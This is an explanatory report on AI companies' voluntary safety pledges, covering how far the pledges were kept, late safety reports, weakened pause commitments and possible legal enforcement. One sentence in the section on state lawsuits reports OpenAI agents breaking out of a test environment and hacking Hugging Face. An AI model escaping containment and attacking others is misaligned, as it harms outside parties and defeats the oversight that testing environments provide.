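# Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, 2023–2025: whether they were kept and whether they lead to law

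## What did the companies promise?

Voluntary safety commitments are public promises that AI companies make to governments about how they will build, test and release their models. Companies face no legal penalty for breaking them. Two sets matter most. In July 2023, seven American companies agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined in February 2025. Both sets mainly cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

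The White House presented its set of commitments as a first step toward binding rules. Critics and supporters have since argued over whether such pledges lead to law or replace it. Much of that argument depends on whether the companies kept their promises, which is hard to judge because the wording is vague.

| Date | Commitments | Companies that joined |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
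| September 2023 | White House | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| May 2024 | Seoul | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI |
| July 2024 | White House | Apple |
| February 2025 | Seoul | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

Ten companies signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. Apple signed only the White House commitments, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Seoul ones.

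### The eight White House commitments

The White House, in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), listed eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust:

1. Red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it do harm or fail. Companies use both their own staff and outside experts, and look at help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-copying, and bias.
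2. Sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Companies set up or join a forum for this.
3. Protecting unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model (whoever copies them has the model). Companies limit access to staff who need it, run a program to detect insider threats, and store the weights securely.
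4. Rewarding outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Helping people recognize AI-generated audio and images, through watermarks or records of origin. Text is not covered, and neither is content that is obviously artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.
6. Publishing reports on what each significant new model can do, where it falls short and which uses suit it, along with the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.
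7. Giving priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and empowering the company's own trust and safety teams.
8. Building AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and supporting education and training.

The sixth commitment is important to the later record because outsiders can check whether companies kept it. Companies usually meet it by publishing a system card, also called a model card, which describes a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. Anthropic says its cards cover benchmark performance, known limitations, safety evaluations, red-teaming results and some information on training. The White House text sets no deadline for publishing a report, so a company that releases a model in March and its card in April can argue that it has kept the promise, even though users went without the information for the first weeks.

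The July 2023 commitments that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day each later model is released. If it means July 2023, these commitments cover nearly every flagship model of recent years, but if it means the day of release, they cover only models more powerful than all their rivals.

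In September the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the benchmark for which models were covered from the industry frontier to a company's own most advanced model. If a company whose best model trailed GPT-4 released a better one that still trailed GPT-4, the September wording covered it but the July wording did not. Neither version covered a smaller, cheaper model that fell short of the company's existing best. In both versions, the detailed red-teaming and reporting duties applied only to public releases, so they did not cover models that a company used only internally.

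The September text was also looser in other ways. Companies promised to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and their promises on red-teaming and information sharing were subject to privacy law and contractual obligations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that companies in quite different businesses made the same promises, so some pledged to guard model weights even though they largely did not develop models.

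In both versions, the companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. Neither version specifies which country's regulations count, or whether a state law would be enough. In July 2023 the White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations. When it announced the second round in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), it described them as a bridge to government action.

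Part of that action came in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Apple joined the commitments the following July, and the White House wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) that the order had built on them. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the commitments. Anthropic took them off its website early that year, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), though its co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honor them. By August 2025 Anthropic was listing them among its voluntary commitments.

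### The Seoul commitments

The companies at Seoul affirmed all eight White House practices in a single sentence, without the detail. They added a method for deciding when a model is too dangerous. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the four late signatories on 7 February, days before that summit.

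*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the policy archive AGORA, reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. In Paragraph I, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, so assessment can begin earlier than under the White House duties tied to public release.

Under paragraph II, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate. A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. The Seoul wording places it at the point where a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. The company explains how it chose its thresholds, gives examples of intolerable situations, and monitors how close its models are to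 the thresholds. Under paragraph III, the company describes the mitigations that will keep risk below the thresholds, such as changing a model's behavior or securing its weights.

Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise in either set. Companies set out what they will do if a model's risks reach a threshold, and they continue developing and deploying it only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", which is a pause commitment. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, described it in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* as setting levels of risk beyond which companies "won't release their models". Her summary leaves out development and sounds firmer than the text, because the company that wants to release the model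 also sets the threshold, measures the risk and judges whether its safeguards are enough.

In the remaining paragraphs, companies promise to keep investing in better risk assessment (V) and to assign people and resources to carry out the commitments (VI). They also promise to report publicly on implementation (VII), except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, and to share the more sensitive details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Finally, they promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the framework (VIII), though a company could apparently satisfy this by writing that no outsiders take part.

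A revision clause precedes the eight paragraphs of commitments. Under it, the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" may change because the science is still developing, and a company that changes its approach will publish an update with its reasons. The wording allows two readings of how much a company can change. On the narrow reading, it may revise its thresholds and tests, but the duties in the eight paragraphs stay fixed. On the broad reading, the paragraphs are themselves the approaches, so a company may revise even the pause commitment, and only three general outcomes about managing risk, accountability and transparency are fixed.

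### Why a breach is hard to establish

The White House commitments include a promise to red-team models, but the text doesn't specify how many testers to use, for how long, or with what access to the model. Wang and colleagues found that the commitments contain no criteria that would settle whether a company has done enough. To score companies, they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own. The Seoul text is more structured, but it leaves key details to documents that the companies write themselves, so anyone judging whether a company has breached a threshold has to start from that company's own definition of it.

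The commitments also give nobody the job of checking compliance. The Associated Press article *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), published on the day of the first announcement, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Seoul text names no monitor or penalty. It defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed "the most advanced models" but gives no benchmark or list, so a company slightly behind its rivals can doubt whether the commitments apply to its models.

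Another difficulty is that most of the White House commitments require a company to do something but not to show that it has done it. For example, outsiders can't distinguish a company that has an excellent program against insider threats, but keeps quiet about it for sound security reasons, from a company that has no program.

It helps to distinguish three kinds of failure when reading the evidence. A company may fail to do what it promised, for example by releasing a major model that no outside expert has tested. It may do the work but disclose it late or not at all. Or it may rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when, according to Futurism, it dropped its 2023 pledge to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards.

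The three kinds of failure are not equally easy to detect. Outsiders can spot missing or late disclosure by checking dates, and a rewrite by comparing two versions of a policy. Failure to do the promised work usually comes to light only through leaks, investigations or the company's own admission. The public record will therefore cover disclosure and rewriting best, whether or not those are the most dangerous lapses. The failures also differ in whether they breach a commitment. Failing to disclose breaks the sixth White House commitment but not the third, and the Seoul revision clause may permit a rewrite that the company openly explains.

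### Could existing law enforce a pledge?

The commitments set no penalties for breaking them, but companies that do so might be penalized under general consumer law. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC (2016) restated that a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect what they do or buy. The FTC's 1983 policy statement lists failure to perform promised services among misleading practices.

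Soon after the first White House announcement, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that regulators could hold the companies to their public promises. Senior people from each company had publicly affirmed the principles at the White House, and some companies repeated them on their own websites (OpenAI reprinted the list in *Moving AI governance forward*). The FTC had already brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programs such as the US-EU Safe Harbor. It judges claims by the overall impression they give an ordinary consumer, so hedged wording is not a complete defense, and the states have virtually identical powers. The firm conceded that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" leave the companies some leeway, but it thought the promises to test models and to report their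 capabilities and limits were specific enough to act on.

That seems right, but materiality is an obstacle. Someone choosing a chatbot for homework help probably does not care how its maker stores unreleased weights, though a bank buying the same system might. In comments on a 2026 FTC proposal about AI accuracy, the International Center for Law & Economics stressed that liability ordinarily requires a material statement or promise likely to mislead reasonable consumers. It doubted that the AI providers' statements about their products gave the FTC a viable case on accuracy. Kelley Drye's precedents are also weaker than they look, because by its own account most FTC privacy cases end in settlements, so courts have largely not tested the theory.

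Consumer law is even harder to apply when a company rewrites its pledge, because the law can punish a false statement but does not oblige a company to keep making the same promise. In February 2024 FTC staff warned that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it quietly and retroactively loosens its privacy policy after collecting people's data. A safety pledge differs because users have not given the company anything in return that it then exploits. The warning was also aimed at secret changes. A company that announces its new policy and gives reasons, as the Seoul text requires, has not misled anyone about the future.

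The FTC can still pursue deceptive claims about AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), but the recent action has come from the states. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, invokes the state's deceptive-practices law against OpenAI and quotes the company's assurance that safety is "core to our mission". In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The suit relies on the state's law against unfair and unlawful business practices, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive and wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up the resulting profits, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI,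 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

If California wins on the deception claim, companies will have reason to treat their public safety statements as legally risky, and the same could well apply to their pledges to governments. They might respond by keeping their promises more carefully or by promising less.

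## How many of the promises were kept?

Public documents confirm that the companies did roughly half of what they promised the White House. Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the promised safety framework by December 2025, and there is little sign that others have done so since. Both figures come from researchers who worked mainly from the companies' own documents, so they measure disclosure better than conduct.

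### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, for a total of 480 scores. They used what each company had published by 31 December 2024, including model cards, research papers, blog posts and bug bounty rules, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company received one point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero if they did not. Two of the researchers scored every case independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 (76%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

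| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

These scores come from the version of the paper published in conference proceedings in October 2025. Its results section gives an average of 53.3%, although the company scores printed there average 52.5%. The abstracts of different versions give 52%, 53% or 54%, but these differences are not important.

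The commitment to protect model weights, for example, is scored on three indicators, which cover cybersecurity, insider threats and staff access. In the August 2025 version, Wang and colleagues gave two points each to Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, one each to Amazon and Google, and none to the other eleven companies. The total was eight points out of a possible 48, or 17%, the lowest average for any commitment.

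(The results section of the October version gives 22.9%, or 11 points, which seems to be a mistake. Wang and colleagues also write there that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, which leaves ten points at most.)

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything about what they have done. Meta's zero on protecting model weights, for example, may reflect secrecy rather than weak security. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure is possible.

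The scores for the sixth commitment are more informative, because a company that discloses nothing fails to meet it. In the August version the companies earned 72 of 112 possible points (64%). Anthropic earned all seven of its points and Apple earned one. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which they have commercial reasons to advertise anyway. Wang and colleagues did not credit OpenAI, the top scorer overall, with reporting its model's limitations or the uses that suit it, which are two of the seven indicators. Even for this commitment, a zero doesn't prove a breach. The researchers scored each company's flagship model, and the scope of the commitments is vague enough that a company could argue its flagship falls outside them.

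Some of the points are generous too. Watermarking has the highest average, 92%, but only eight of the sixteen companies made audio or image models. The other eight got full marks, largely because they had nothing to label. Leaving out their 32 points would lower the overall average from 53% to 50%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

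### Did signing change what companies did?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier models, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. These differences could mean that committing early, or joining the Forum, makes companies behave better.

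But these are nearly the same comparison, because the July group is the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, no better than Adobe or Palantir, which signed two months later. That suggests the type of company matters more than the date of signing, though one company is weak evidence.

Part of the Forum members' lead also comes from the scoring method. One indicator is whether a company belongs to a forum that shares information on risks, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for it largely based on Forum membership. They suspect that the commitments fitted the July group's existing business practices better. Anthropic, for instance, had already described its red-teaming in 2022, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The company would probably have scored well on red-teaming without any pledge.

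The study can't show that the pledge changed companies' conduct, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for similar companies that never signed. It recommends that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done, partly so that outsiders can tell new practices from those that would have existed anyway.

### Who published a safety framework?

One Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, is easy to check. The most useful record is *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. In December 2025 it listed twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a framework and six as having published nothing. The other two had published something narrower. IBM summarized its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that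 runs on its devices.

Fewer companies met the deadline. At most eleven signatories had a finished framework in time, because xAI released a draft first and the final version only in August 2025. IBM and Samsung had responded by March, when METR (2025) noted in a footnote that their documents were similar to the frameworks it was comparing.

Little has visibly changed since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework two years after signing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the published documents, still gave a total of twelve in November 2026. But METR last revised it in December 2025, so one of the other four (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute) could have published something since.

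Not having a model at the frontier would be a weak excuse for the companies without a published framework, since they chose to sign a document whose most concrete commitment was to publish one. Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. It may therefore have a framework that only regulators can read, but that would not satisfy a promise to publish one.

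Counting publications also treats very different documents as equal. METR recorded whether each framework contains capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development, which correspond to the main Seoul promises. Combining those records with the list of signatories gives this picture for December 2025:

| What the company had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
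| A framework with all three elements | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| A framework without at least one of them | Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| A narrower document | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Only six of the twenty signatories had published a framework with the main elements they had promised. Amazon and xAI lacked conditions for halting development, and Magic lacked conditions for halting deployment. Naver and Nvidia each lacked capability thresholds and one of the two halting conditions, and Cohere lacked capability thresholds and both halting conditions. This test is somewhat strict, because a company could define its thresholds in terms of risk instead of capability. But METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a weak halting condition counted the same as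 a strong one.

### How much do the frameworks commit companies to?

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, examined the same twelve frameworks in much more detail. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

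Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. Some of the gaps are very basic:

- No company scored above 10% on having a process to discover kinds of risk that it was not already tracking.
- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them.
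- Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.
- Only Anthropic described a role like that of an executive risk officer in any detail.

One objection is that the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. Any young industry would do badly by that standard, so a score of 18% might reflect the field's age more than a lack of effort.

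Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage and call their benchmark aspirational. They defend it by arguing that regulators, investors and the public may expect the same kind of assurance from AI companies as from other high-risk industries. They also argue that AI companies may not be able to learn gradually from accidents, as airlines did, because some accidents could be irreversible. Finally, they note that a company that adopted its peers' best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

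That comparison is the more convincing reply. The objection may well explain the 46 points that no company has earned, since some could require methods that don't exist yet. It is a weaker explanation for the 36 points between the median and 54%, because at least one company has already written down each of the commitments involved.

The objection fits some areas better than others. In risk analysis, the best peer practices add up to only 39%, against a median of 17%, which suggests that nobody knows how to do it well. In governance, they add up to 75%, against a median of 20%, and appointing a risk officer or setting up an internal audit doesn't require any scientific progress. However, the 54% figure is for a hypothetical company. No real one has tried to carry out all these commitments together, and a small developer might not have the staff for it.

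A low score does not mean a company breached the Seoul commitments, which contain nothing about risk officers or many of the other practices on the list. The researchers also assessed whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good, so a company could earn marks for defining a threshold even if it was too high to catch a dangerous model. Rankings also depend on which evidence is counted. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here (21% to 20%), but on AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, Meta scored 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their focus on explicit commitments, since other assessments also count things like safety research and model cards.

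The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's leading score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### What the companies say in their defense

Wang and colleagues count eight White House signatories that have given some public account of how they carried out the commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. They found that these accounts were often general and came without proof, and they rejected some of the claims. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers counted that as public reporting and reserved the information-sharing points for companies that shared something beyond it. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty program but did not specify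 that it covered the company's AI systems.

Anthropic's account had the most useful format because it lists each commitment next to the actions the company says it took, which gives outsiders specific claims to check. Nobody requires the other companies to do the same. For its own assessment, the Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, had to email Amazon's press office in December 2024 to ask for a statement on progress.

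Another defense is that the commitments were worth making even if companies carried them out unevenly. Several people told Transformer, for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that the pledges were a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. That may be right, but the pledges' value to lawmakers is a separate question from whether companies kept them.

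Cohere's framework leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, as well as the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves, because the company considers the research on how likely these risks are immature. The evidence is limited, but a safety framework is meant to prepare a company for capabilities that have not yet appeared, and the evidence on those will nearly always be immature.

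Companies also say they are putting their frameworks into practice. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented most of the policies and safeguards in its framework. The institute gives Meta the same status and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders would need independent audits to confirm such claims.

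## Which disclosures came late, and which promises were weakened?

In 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI each released a major AI system weeks before publishing its safety report, and OpenAI released another model without one. The late and missing reports are the best-known complaints about the commitments. Companies' changes to their pause commitments matter more, because those commitments were the strongest promises they had made.

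### Late and missing reports

| System | Company | Public release | First safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

OpenAI first offered Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, to subscribers paying $200 a month. It published the system card on the day it opened the tool to cheaper plans, though it said it had done its safety testing before the first launch. OpenAI seems to have thought that only the wider release called for a system card.

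Google gave a similar explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it launched as an "experimental" release and opened to free users within days. In early April a Google product head told TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model and would publish a model card once the model was generally available. Google published a six-page card on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April, both well before general availability in June.

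In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They argued that calling a model experimental is no excuse when the public can use it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It told Time magazine that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, only after the release.

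The wording supports the lawmakers less than the dates suggest:

- **White House, sixth commitment (public reports).** Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro its most intelligent model and it led a popular leaderboard at launch, so the commitment covered it on any reading. There is no exception for experimental releases. But there is no deadline either, so a card that came three weeks late arguably still counts.
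- **Seoul, paragraph I (assessing risks before deployment).** Google said it had done this, and nothing public contradicts it. The paragraph doesn't require a government to do the testing, so sharing the model with the institute late was not a breach.
- **Seoul, paragraph VII (reporting on implementation).** This does not require a separate report for each model.
- **Seoul, paragraph VIII (explaining how outsiders take part).** This is the clause Google most plausibly broke, because it disclosed the institute's late access only five months after the release, in answer to a journalist. Even here, the text sets no date.

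Google therefore defeated the purpose of public reporting for three weeks, but it probably did not break the letter of the sixth commitment.

OpenAI argued that the commitments did not cover GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model and would not get its own system card. When OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, the company also said the model was no more intelligent than o3, which it had already reported on.

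Whether the promise covered GPT-4.1 depends on what the July 2023 text means by the "current" frontier. If it means the frontier in 2023, OpenAI broke its promise, because GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4. If the frontier moves as new models come out, GPT-4.1 falls outside the promise, because stronger models were already on the market. The Seoul definition also supports this second reading, which is OpenAI's. It is probably the more natural one, since a fixed benchmark would eventually cover small, cheap models. But it also lets a company release a widely used model and decide for itself that it owes the public no report.

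xAI never signed the White House commitments, so it had not promised a report on Grok 4. It had promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. That month it issued a draft, which applied only to future models, and said a revised version would follow within three months. It let that date pass without comment. The Future of Life Institute dates the final framework to 20 August, the same day as the Grok 4 model card. For six weeks, xAI was selling what it called the world's most intelligent model with neither a finished framework nor a published safety report. This is the clearest breach of the four cases, because the promise had a date and xAI missed it.

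### What did Anthropic remove from its policy?

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and tied each to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If a model was about to reach the next capability level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to stop. Since May 2025, Anthropic has applied ASL-3, which mainly guards against people with modest resources using its models to make chemical or biological weapons.

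Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that arrangement. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organization GovAI, go through the changes. The main removals were:

- **The pause commitment.** Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It deleted that language.
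- **Safeguards for later levels.** The old policy looked two levels ahead, although Anthropic never clearly defined ASL-4. The new one looks only one level ahead.
- **Protection against theft by states.** Anthropic moved a demanding security standard for model weights, RAND Security Level 4, from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.
- **A safety case for AI that does AI research.** Anthropic had promised to explain how it had made the risks acceptable once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It dropped both this threshold and the promise.

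The last change, which removed the entry-level threshold, came at an awkward time. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. However, Anthropic had already promised reports on sabotage risk for its more capable models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the log entry. Williams and Freund also stress that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place.

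### What did Anthropic add?

The new policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as "hard commitments". One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including threats from its own AI systems. By 2 April, Anthropic had reported meeting two of the goals. One of these required it only to launch ambitious security research projects, not to complete them.

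Anthropic also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. In each report, unlike in a system card, Anthropic must assess the overall level of risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

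External review is a weaker addition than it sounds. Anthropic must commission it only if two conditions hold:

1. The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress.
2. Anthropic has redacted so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions.

Anthropic's leadership, board or trust decides whether the second condition is met. The policy's summary table lists external review at this capability level without the redaction condition, but according to a footnote, the table creates no separate commitments.

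Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, which adds nothing to the commitment, since any company is free to pause. Version 3.2, from April 2026, improved the policy by giving the trust the power to request external reviews and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, still says the company cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

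### Why did Anthropic make the change?

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one stops while the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

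In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish.
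- Governments had acted slowly, and safety had gained little traction at the US federal level.
- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. That seems right, and it is a good reason to distrust thresholds that companies assess themselves. But Anthropic still assesses its own models under the new policy.

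The collective action argument is harder to judge. It explains why a company might not want to pause while its rivals continue, but it does less to explain the timing, since Anthropic says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The old policy also had an escape clause. In the first version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version on, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have pressed the US government to regulate.

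So the pause was already conditional before February 2026, but the default changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Critics say people were relying on the old default. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct that impression. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reports.

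Even so, they are mildly in favor. As they see it, Anthropic could keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They prefer dropping it openly because using the escape clause would tempt the company to argue that its models added little to the existing risk. That temptation remains, because the new policy lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly on those grounds, although it now has to publish the argument and sometimes get the board's approval.

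### How do promises now depend on rivals?

Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic must match their level of protection and delay until it does. If just one rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay.

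These conditions will rarely be met. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models and internal safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A single careless competitor would also rule out the second situation.

By contrast, OpenAI's framework, last revised in April 2025, requires safeguards at set thresholds and still provides for halting development at the highest one. But it allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards in light of the risk that other companies' releases already pose. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, avoid raising the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other companies'. This is similar to Anthropic's old escape clause. Requiring OpenAI to be more protective than a rival offers little protection if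 that rival has almost no safeguards.

Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest of the three. In its first framework, in May 2024, the company said that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment or take other steps to control the model. In the February 2025 version, it described its security levels as recommendations for the field. It also said its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures, but did not specify how many others or how similar the measures had to be.

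### Does this break the Seoul commitments?

Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with the pause commitment in Paragraph IV of the Seoul text. Under the policy, Anthropic might knowingly go ahead with a high-risk model because its rivals are doing so, but Paragraph IV makes no exception for what competitors do.

One of Anthropic's two possible defenses is the revision clause. Anthropic met the clause's conditions by publishing the new policy and its reasons on the day the policy took effect. The change was allowed if the clause is read broadly, as letting companies revise even the pause commitment, but on the narrow reading the duty to pause still stands.

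The other defense is that each company sets its own thresholds under the Seoul commitments and may consider "other relevant risk factors". Anthropic could say that a risk is intolerable only when it outweighs the benefits, given what rivals are doing. That would satisfy the wording, but the threshold would rise as the industry became more reckless.

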